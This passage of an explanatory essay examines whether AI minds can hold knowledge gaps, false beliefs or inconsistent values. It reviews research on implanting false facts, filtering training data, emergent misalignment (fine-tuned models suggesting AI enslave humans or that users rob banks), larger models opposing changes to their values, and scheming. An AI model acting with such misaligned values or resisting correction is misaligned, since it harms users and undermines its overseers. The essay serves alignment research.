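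Slocum and colleagues found that larger models were, if anything, easier to deceive in this way. But the method requires a separate round of training for each fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to use a single round for all facts. Training on many false facts is meant to make the model treat any fact marked in its prompt as something it learned long ago. The results come close to separate training on some tests and fall short on others, but the model believes new claims more often when it has been trained on more facts.

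### Leaving out a whole subject

Giving a model a gap is easier than giving it a false belief, because the maker can leave texts out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biology that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a later stage. They repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total amount of training the same.

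The filtered models did no better than chance on a fill-in-the-answer test of the missing subject, but showed no loss on tests of other academic subjects, reading, common sense and everyday physics. They also did well on reading tests that included a passage about the missing subject, so they could still understand it. Because they lacked the knowledge but could still learn it, they are a milder kind of counterexample to the idea that a capable mind can't have gaps.

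Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine but keep its knowledge of biology. They deleted individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from an article about farming that mentioned a disease in one sentence. After this filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, with the model matching an ordinary one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

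On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as someone guessing. When they answered health questions in their own words, many of the answers were nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The filtered models did slightly worse than ordinary models in biology, which is closely related to medicine, and showed no detectable loss in other sciences or in the humanities. If knowledge of medicine were essential to a model's other abilities, the losses would have been much more widespread.

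The models' internal activity also seemed to reflect which subject they hadn't learned. A probe reading that activity could tell medical words from others almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but it did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models were distinguishing words they had trained on from words they hadn't. A builder could use this to make a model decline questions about the missing subject without teaching it the subject first. The filter for 333 couldn't work so simply, because the calculations that lead to 333 look just like other arithmetic.

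These experiments show that a language model can lack knowledge of a whole subject with little loss of its other knowledge. But the models were far smaller than today's leading ones and not very capable. A more capable mind might fill the gap by reasoning.

### Working out what nobody wrote down

Someone who deletes every sentence that states a fact may leave many sentences that imply it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can infer a fact from such sentences. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337", which was really Paris. Each distance puts the place on a circle around a known city, and three such circles are usually enough to fix its location. They used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris and added small errors to the distances, so that the model couldn't match them to memorised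 figures.

The test included no distances, and the model wasn't allowed to write out any reasoning. It named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time on average across five cities. It could also use what it had learned, for instance to choose a typical local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

In another task, each model trained on a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, so no single training example could have revealed which coin it was. The models' stated answers were often wrong, but in 22 of 24 cases the researchers could identify the coin from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

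GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. The models failed to describe some fairly simple mathematical functions, and the researchers doubted that models of that time could infer dangerous knowledge from scattered hints. Researchers later found more examples of the ability. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model fine-tuned on insecure code could describe its own code as insecure.

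These results are compatible with the success of filtering. Distances determine where a city is, but a small model can't infer from the rest of biology which drug works best for which disease. Doctors usually had to find that out by trying drugs on patients. A much better reasoner could narrow down the possibilities, and might sometimes predict the answer from chemistry, but would still need data in many cases.

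### Knowing a fact in only one direction

Models can also fail to make connections that seem far easier than locating a city. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented people and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them, with 30 wordings of each fact. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model named the person from the description 96.7% of the time. It never did so when the training sentences put the name first, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

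The researchers found a similar difference for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name her son. The model could reverse a fact that appeared in its prompt, so the logic wasn't the problem.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of words, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. Many of the rare facts may appear in only one direction. They propose also training on text in reverse order, while keeping names intact.

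Whether a model has the reversal curse also depends on how it is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama, which has a different training objective, scored zero. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to overcome the problem in ordinary language models just by changing the training data. It also cites evidence that diffusion language models, which learn to repair damaged text instead of always predicting the next word, can avoid the problem. A capable mind trained differently therefore needn't have the curse.

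A model that can state a fact in both directions hasn't necessarily connected the two. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models that had learned to reverse facts and found little evidence of a single stored fact that worked both ways. The models seemed to store "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" separately, so someone could correct one and leave the other wrong.

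Larger models aren't always better at connecting facts. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tested whether models extend new facts along a classification, as a person who learns that several birds share a property may expect another bird to have it. Models did this better after more initial training, but larger models did it less readily than smaller ones. The larger models memorised the new facts faster, so they may have had less need to learn the pattern. Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite effect of size with GPT-4, though the tasks were different and the models in the newer study were much smaller.

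A model that can write out its reasoning could also find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son without recalling him directly. It could list famous actors, recall each one's mother, and stop at Tom Cruise. This is slow and works only if the list includes him, but it can close the gap without new training.

### The cost of keeping a gap

A gap is easy to maintain when nothing else reveals the missing fact and hardly anything else uses it. It becomes harder to maintain as the mind gains more routes to discovering the fact. Suppose a builder closes each route with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. A fact with k routes then stays hidden with a probability of 0.99^k, which is about 97% for 3 routes but only 5% for 300. To hide the fact with 300 routes as reliably as the one with 3, the builder would have to close each route with a probability of 99.99%. Real routes aren't independent, since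 deleting one rule may close many at once, but the mind usually needs such a rule for other things too.

So the knowledge claim holds only for well-connected facts, such as that 333 is not prime or that copper conducts electricity, and even then it has exceptions. A mind can have a gap or a false belief about such a fact only if its builder damages much of the surrounding knowledge, or if the mind keeps failing to combine things it knows.

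Medical knowledge was easy to remove from small models, but an understanding of people would probably be much harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but works badly for general tendencies such as rudeness. Nearly all text reveals something about people, so a company that wanted an engineer who knew nothing about them would have to remove far more than 9% of the documents, and then stop the engineer from learning about people from its clients.

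We don't yet know whether a gap becomes harder to keep as a mind becomes more capable. A better reasoner can work out missing facts that a worse one couldn't, so a gap that survives in a 1.8-billion-parameter model might not survive in a much stronger one. Yet Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. The larger unfiltered models learned much more medicine, while the larger filtered ones couldn't make up for the missing text by reasoning. If more capable models do eventually fill such gaps by reasoning, they should first recover facts that other facts imply, and only much later, if ever, facts that someone has to observe.

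## Whether an AI's values hold together as it becomes more capable

Small language models can lose their knowledge of medicine and keep nearly all their knowledge of biology, but values seem harder to separate from one another. In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write unsafe code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

The value claim is about a link between a mind's knowledge and its goals, but experiments like Betley's mostly test the link between one value and another. If changing one value changes many, it will be hard to build a mind that is decent in most matters and vicious in one.

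### Bad code, then bad advice

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. Each paired an ordinary request, such as to write a function that copies a file, with code that had a security flaw. Nothing in the examples labelled the code as insecure (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code about 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none, according to *AIs behaving badly*, Scimex's summary of the version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026. For example, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* puts the rate of harmful answers at 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*. An AI is misaligned if its goals or behaviour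 differ from what its makers intended.

According to The Decoder, a control model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure answers when the users had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. So insecure code alone doesn't cause the effect. A flawed program is helpful to a teacher who asked for it, but giving it to a stranger without mentioning the flaw is a kind of betrayal.

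The researchers also found that their model behaved differently from a "jailbroken" one, which had learned to comply with harmful requests. The amount of training also mattered, since 500 different examples produced little misalignment.

The researchers chose questions that might bring out bad answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so the 20% doesn't measure how often it would give bad answers in everyday use. Even on these questions, most answers were harmless. The bad habit was much stronger in code than elsewhere, so the model's values were linked but did not all change together.

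### A shared character

According to the publisher's summary in Nature Asia (2026), it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads. The best-known explanation comes from OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The paper first showed that the effect isn't limited to training on code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set caused broad misalignment. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on good advice stayed aligned.

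The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the models. This tool splits a model's internal activity into many *features*, which often correspond to a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them to find out which affected behaviour. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona", because the training texts that activated it most were usually quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

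Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns from human writing to imitate many characters, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, so the model also picks up that character's other habits.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model is 99% inclined to imitate a helpful character, who gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and 1% inclined to imitate a malicious one, who gives a bad answer 90% of the time. The malicious character is 90 times as likely to give a bad answer, so training on one raises the odds in its favour from 1:99 to 90:99, a probability of about 48%. A second raises them to 8,100:99, or about 99%. But if the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, the helpful character would be just as likely to supply it, so the odds stay at 1:99. Real fine-tuning changes a model much more slowly and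 less completely, but the calculation fits the result of the educational condition.

In some experiments, the researchers trained a reasoning model using only a score that rewarded wrong answers. The model became misaligned even though it saw no examples of malicious writing during this training, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona. This supports the idea that the model already had this persona before the training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds more direct evidence. It identified persona directions in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, then intervened on them and compared the effects with those of random directions.

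Emergent misalignment involves more than a single evil character, though. Several of the ten features that most affected misalignment concerned sarcasm, and the kind of bad behaviour varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention control or violations of privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar mixture in other models. Features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and getting round restrictions became stronger, while those for refusal and empathy became weaker. Most of the features that changed a lot had no obvious connection with alignment.

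### How far the change spreads

Later experiments reproduce the basic effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports, and found that they gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of questions on other subjects. But two studies from the summer of 2026 dispute how general the effect is.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads more to questions that are similar to the fine-tuning examples. They measured how close each of 822 test questions was to those examples in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The closer the question, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. When they rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice,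 while keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average.

They also looked for a shared direction of misalignment in the models' internal activity. A similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it *more* misaligned.

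Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a change of persona. Models that they told to be evil showed no link between distance and malice, as expected if the whole character had changed. This is good evidence against a complete switch to one evil character, but weaker evidence against several partial characters that each take over in some situations. Wang and colleagues had already found that insecure code produced the most unusual pattern of misbehaviour. The malice scores are also rough, because another model assigned them and its scores correlated with human ones at only about 0.6.

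The other dispute is about how easily misalignment can be reversed. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of it from the model trained on insecure code with just 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar recovery with financial advice, but one that depended largely on answer length. About 40 good examples restored a misaligned model, and further bad training then had little effect. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, however, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the recovered model again. These experiments used only one model, so they don't overturn Wang and colleagues' result, but they suggest that a change in style may be mistaken for a change in values.

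A model's values therefore seem to be partly integrated. Learning bad medical advice affects a model's financial advice more than it affects its code.

### Why a narrow fault costs more

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked why fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice doesn't just teach it to give bad medical advice, which would be enough to fit the training examples. They found that a model can learn only this narrow behavior, but that general misalignment is easier to learn. According to the summary in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, the generally misaligned solution consistently achieves a lower loss, meaning that it fits the narrow training examples better.

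To get the narrow version, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects, an approach that *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also describes. Training of this kind minimises a sum:

total = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence measures how much the new model's answer probabilities differ from the old model's, and is zero if they match. The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. With a high enough λ, the model learns to give bad medical advice without changing its other answers. But Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that this narrow solution was less stable than the general one, because small disturbances to the model's internal numbers damaged it more.

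Ordinary changes to training don't seem to be enough to stop a model trained on a narrow task from becoming misaligned elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow training set. They found no strong case of a model that learned the examples equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods for preventing unwanted changes in behaviour outside the training task. Mixing in examples of good behaviour was not enough. A KL penalty did better than more sophisticated methods, but every method traded some of the model's ability at the new task for alignment elsewhere.

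This is the most direct evidence so far about how much harder it is to train a mind with inconsistent values. A company that wanted its AI engineer to deceive clients about the price of steel but be honest about everything else would have to teach it to lie and also where to stop, which the examples of lying don't teach. Teaching it to lie in general would take less training, because the training could strengthen a dishonest character that the model can already imitate.

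Yet the company could overcome this difficulty, so the narrow liar is possible. Part of the difficulty comes from the material that language models learn from. One expert in the Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI* suggests that forums where people share insecure code may also contain discussion of other crimes. If so, a model links bad code with crime because people do. An AI trained without human writing might link different things, and some combinations that are hard for a language model might be easy for it.

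We also don't know whether these links get stronger as models become more capable. The rise from 20% in GPT-4o to 50% in GPT-4.1 suggests they might. Betley said more powerful models generalise better, but considers it plausible, not established, that larger models are more affected. Wang and colleagues mention an experiment by Turner's group in which a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, so a model doesn't have to be very large to be affected.

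### Whether preferences become consistent

A model's values could be strongly connected and still contradict one another, like those of the candidate who kept paying the dean to swap her contracts. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models have more consistent preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

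Because a model may answer differently each time, the researchers gave each event x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x). In their model of choice, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ turns a position on a standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. If μ is 2 for the parrot and 1 for a goldfish, and both spreads are 0.7, the fraction is about 1 and a model picks the parrot about 84% of the time. The better these numbers predict a model's choices between pairs of events, the more its preferences resemble a single ranking.

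They predicted the choices of larger models better. Cycles like the candidate's fell below 1% for the largest models. Choosing between each pair at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results for three events are cycles. Larger models also treated gambles more consistently, valuing a 50% chance of an event at closer to half the value of the event itself. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. This is a clear tendency, but they still often chose something else.

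Critics object that these answers depend on how someone asks the question. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025) that models' apparent cultural values are unstable across question formats. Mazeika and colleagues deal with one source of instability by swapping the order of the two options and averaging the results. Suppose a model picks the parrot 95% of the time when it is option A and 45% when it is option B. The average is 70%, which counts as a preference for the parrot, even though the model's favourite changed with the order. Averaging is reasonable if the effect of order is noise, but it can't show that the model would keep the same preference if the question were worded differently or allowed "neither" as an answer.

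Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they say the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. They treat the calculated rate as its hidden value. However, the model could equally have one tendency when it must choose between "A" and "B" and another when it explains its principles, with neither more real than the other. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that, within one format, larger models rank a wide range of events more consistently than smaller ones do.

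### Whether behaviour becomes consistent

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency differently and found a less clear-cut result. It divides a model's error into *bias*, which comes from making the same mistake each time, and *variance*, which comes from making different mistakes. For numerical answers, the average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error.

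Suppose two models each estimate twice how many tonnes a footbridge can carry, and the correct answer is 10.

| | Estimates | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 12, 16 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Large model | 9, 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The large model is much more accurate than the small one and no more erratic, but its error-incoherence is four times as high because its bias is lower and its variance is the same. A rise in this measure means that randomness accounts for a larger share of the remaining mistakes, which can happen without the model's behaviour becoming more random.

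Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Their clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

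Harder questions take longer, which could explain this. But the pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though they were about equally accurate. Instructing a model to reason for longer usually reduced error-incoherence slightly, so length itself may not be the cause. Perhaps models reason for longer once their reasoning has gone off track.

On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

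Averaging several attempts helps because it divides the variance by the number of attempts without changing the bias. If the large model in the table averaged four independent estimates, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. But the averaging has to happen before anyone acts on the estimates, for example before an engineer uses them to build a bridge.

Most of these tests measure knowledge and skill more than values. A student who doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question may guess differently each time, but that doesn't mean her values are confused. The safety questions come closer to measuring values. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time when asked about being disconnected, although different responses don't always reflect different values. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had well-chosen targets. They worry that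 if a company trains a model towards the wrong target, bias will come to dominate, because a more capable model will hit that target more reliably. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones handle much longer tasks, so the exact levels may have changed.

### Steady preferences and erratic actions

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. *Utility Engineering* combines many answers to find what a model tends to prefer, while *The Hot Mess of AI* measures how much its individual attempts vary. A model that has a perfectly consistent ranking and follows it 90% of the time would show no cycles in its combined answers. But if each choice is independent, the model would have only a 12% chance (0.9^20) of following its ranking throughout a task with 20 choices.

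If both studies are right, many failures of capable AIs on long tasks will look like accidents, and few like steps in a plan. Steady preferences would still matter, because companies run the same model many times. If a million copies of an AI engineer each make random errors in how much steel to order, some will order too much and others too little, so the total will be about right. But if every copy also has a slight preference for steel, the total will be too high.

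None of this makes the preferences good. In emergent misalignment, the links between a model's values let a bad lesson in one subject do harm in others. Knowledge also did not obviously protect the model from bad values, although the value claim predicts that it would. Quanta Magazine reports that when the researchers asked the model trained on insecure code to rate its own alignment, it gave itself 40 out of 100. A self-rating is weak evidence of self-knowledge, but the model could apparently describe its fault and still have it, much as Bensinger's genie knows but doesn't care.

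Greater consistency could even make bad values harder to correct. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, at least in their stated preferences. These models also tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force, but they could value human lives unequally. The researchers then retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias. The new preferences carried over to situations outside the training, so a deliberate correction can spread between linked values, just as a fault can.

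## How large the space of possible minds is under coherence constraints

Larger language models seem to rank events more consistently than smaller ones do. Suppose every capable mind had to be coherent. People who argue about how many kinds of mind would be left often confuse three quantities: the number of minds that remain, their share of the original space, and the probability that a given process produces one of them. If a thousand of a city's million houses have red doors, there are many red doors, but they make up only 0.1% of the houses. The chance of seeing one also depends on the route, since a postman who delivers only to a street of red doors will see no other kind.

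### Consistent beliefs

Suppose a mind answers yes or no to 1,000 statements. A hundred of them are independent, such as "copper conducts electricity" and "the shop is shut", so the answer to one leaves the others open. The other 900 combine these using "and", "or" and "not", as in "copper conducts electricity and the shop is shut". There are 2^1000 possible sets of answers, about 10^301. But the answers to the 100 independent statements determine which answers to the other 900 are consistent with them, so only 2^100 sets, about 10^30, are consistent.

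Consistency rules out all but one in 10^271 of these minds, but that still leaves more than ten million trillion for every human who has ever lived. They also disagree about everything. For example, half of them (2^99) believe that copper doesn't conduct electricity. To be consistent, those minds must also reject "copper conducts electricity and the shop is shut" and every other statement that implies that copper conducts. Consistency therefore allows an engineer who is wrong about copper everywhere, but not one whose false belief about copper affects nothing else.

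Evidence rules out many more possible minds. If observation settles 90 of the 100 independent statements, and the mind accepts the results, only 2^10, or 1,024, consistent sets of answers are left.

Cherniak's calculation showed that perfect consistency is also an unrealistic requirement. If we let a mind get up to ten of the 900 combined statements wrong, about 10^53 sets of answers qualify. These slightly inconsistent minds outnumber the perfectly consistent ones by about 10^23 to one, but they are still only one in 10^248 of the original space. Almost any realistic standard of coherence will similarly rule out nearly all of the original space and still leave a huge number of possible minds.

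### Consistent preferences

The same thing happens with preferences. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so a mind that always prefers one member of each pair can have any of 2^45 patterns of preference, or about 3.5 × 10^13. A pattern has no cycles only if it ranks all ten outcomes from best to worst. There are 10! = 3,628,800 such rankings, so about one pattern in 9.7 million has no cycles.

Each outcome comes first in exactly a tenth of those orders, so a mind that most wants steel in bridges is as common among them as a mind that most wants people to be safe. Yudkowsky accepts this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he notes that three pizza toppings have six consistent orderings. Any of the six would keep a person from paying for a series of trades that ends with the topping they started with, so logic doesn't determine which topping they should prefer.

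As the number of outcomes grows, the number of rankings rises but their share of the possible patterns falls. Four outcomes have 24 rankings, or 37.5% of the possible patterns. A hundred outcomes have about 10^158 rankings, only one in 10^1332 of the patterns. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues that maximising a single utility function is an extremely strong constraint, and that it should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and so more complex. The falling share fits his view. If preferences were picked at random, this falling share would be a good reason to expect intelligent minds to be incoherent.

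Manheim (2024), in *Most Minds are Irrational*, uses the same count of rankings to make the intuition in his title precise. But he doesn't think the count describes actual minds, because people don't choose their preferences at random. He doubts, for instance, that anyone prefers an apple to a million dollars. He also points out that if he had defined the space to contain only rankings, every mind in it would have been rational.

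Manheim thinks chess is less open to this objection, because nobody can assume that an agent plays perfectly. Claude Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 reasonable moves at each turn of a 40-move game. If only one of them is best each time, only one in 30^40 (about 10^59) ways of playing is perfect. But by this standard, every grandmaster is irrational. Manheim suggests counting agents as partly rational if they play somewhat better than others, and he suspects that almost all possible chess programs would still do badly. One existing program picks legal moves at random, and it wins only occasionally, against some of the worst programs.

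### Infinitely many programs

Yampolskiy gets a much larger number because he counts minds as programs. Every program is a string of bits, which can be read as a whole number, though most whole numbers don't encode a mind. He argues that there are still infinitely many minds, because you can always copy a mind whose favourite number is N and change that number to N + 1.

The trick works on both perfectly coherent minds and minds with circular preferences, so there are infinitely many of each. The share of minds that are coherent therefore has no definite value, because it depends on the order in which the minds are listed. The same is true of the share of whole numbers that are even. In the usual order, every second number is even. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, every whole number still appears exactly once, but only every third one is even.

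A limit on size would make the number finite again, and Yampolskiy accepts that physics sets one for any mind that actually runs. But the number would still depend on what counts as a different mind. He also gets infinitely many designs by varying how long a mind pauses after each step, from one nanosecond to two, three and so on, and he treats a person who learns a new fact as arguably a new mind. Counting this way raises the total without adding new kinds of mind. If the question is whether an engineer could fail to understand people, a billion copies of her with different favourite numbers are no better evidence than one.

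### Whether capable agents have to be coherent

So far coherence has been only an assumption. The usual argument for it is that an incoherent agent will sometimes give up things it wants, as in a money pump, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI would not. Such an AI would therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, calls this "a surprisingly simple argument" for predicting what advanced AI will do. Two objections to it change how many minds count as possible.

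Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function gives the agent a point for each action that matches what it actually does in that situation, and nothing for any other action, so the agent always gets a perfect score. Even a robot that only twitches maximises utility if the utility comes from twitching at the right moments. Gustafsson's candidate, who paid the dean $60 to end up with her original contract, might have valued the series of exchanges itself. If utility can depend on an agent's whole history, coherence excludes none of the 2^45 patterns of choice.

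Shah's mathematics is not in dispute. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that any observed behaviour is compatible with coherence. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and the pursuit of goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends such a connection. By goal-directed she means consistently doing whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely.

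The connection is easiest to see for an agent that cares only about the final state of the world and gets no reward along the way, as in Wentworth and Lorell's *A simple toy coherence theorem*. This rules out an agent that goes in circles because it values doing so. But any behavior would still be coherent for an agent that valued every final state equally, so coherence limits what the agent does only if it prefers some final states to others.

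Real AIs may come to care about results because people train them to produce results. According to Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, programmers who see their AI wasting money on circular taxi rides will fix the problem to stop the waste, even if they have never heard of a coherence theorem. This seems right, but the pressure to be coherent then comes from the people paying for the rides, who will fix the costly inconsistencies they notice and may leave the rest.

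Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to a different step. The most cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem is not about exploitation. One of the axioms is completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

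Thornley's counterexample is an agent that is choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg with the dollar. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which completeness forbids.

A money pump could exploit this agent. The agent could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar without ever choosing something it liked less than what it was holding. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. It would then keep the album. He shows that this policy never makes the agent act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades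 and reason backwards from them.

One critic replied by proving that an agent's preferences have no cycles if it has a price for every swap and no series of swaps can drain its money. Thornley accepts the theorem, but it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every swap, and expected utility theory requires more than the absence of cycles. Thornley's policy also requires the agent to remember everything it has turned down. Once the agent has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses to trade the album for the egg, just as if it preferred the album. Some readers therefore think that the policy brings back coherence indirectly.

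The table shows how much depends on completeness. It counts the possible patterns of strict preference under different requirements.

| Requirement | 3 outcomes | 10 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A preference between every pair, cycles allowed | 8 | 35,184,372,088,832 |
| A strict ranking | 6 | 3,628,800 |
| A ranking that may have ties | 13 | 102,247,563 |
| Transitive preferences that may have gaps | 19 | 6,611,065,248,783 |

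For ten outcomes, allowing gaps leaves about 1.8 million times as many patterns as strict rankings do. Whether coherence leaves millions or trillions of patterns therefore depends on an axiom that money-pump arguments may not be enough to justify. None of the requirements in the table favours one outcome over another, so the dispute makes little difference to whether an intelligent mind could have a foolish goal.

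### Why a count is not a probability

To make a prediction from any of these numbers, we need a *measure*, which gives each design a weight so that the weights add up to 1. If each weight is the chance that some process will produce that design, the chance of getting a coherent mind is the total weight of the coherent designs.

How rare coherent minds are depends on the probability given to each design. Suppose one factory builds minds with preferences over ten outcomes by randomly setting 45 switches, one for each pair of outcomes. About one in 9.7 million of these minds has preferences without cycles. A second factory writes the ten outcomes on cards, shuffles them, and builds a mind that always prefers the outcome higher in the deck, so its minds never have cyclic preferences. The first factory could make every mind that the second makes. Counting designs can't show which factory resembles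 the training of a language model.

There is some reason to expect the second. A ranking of ten outcomes takes about 22 bits to store, while a separate preference for each of the 45 pairs takes 45 bits. For a thousand outcomes, the figures are about 8,530 and 499,500 bits. A learner with limited memory therefore has an incentive to use a ranking, even if nobody ever tries to exploit its preferences. The evidence on language models also seems to favor the second, since Mazeika and colleagues found hardly any preference cycles in the largest ones.

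People have nonetheless tried to predict what AI will be like by counting possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of the argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith used an argument of this kind in a 2023 report on *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims while planning to gain power. The argument is that an AI with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to scheme, whereas relatively few of those goals are ones its makers wanted.

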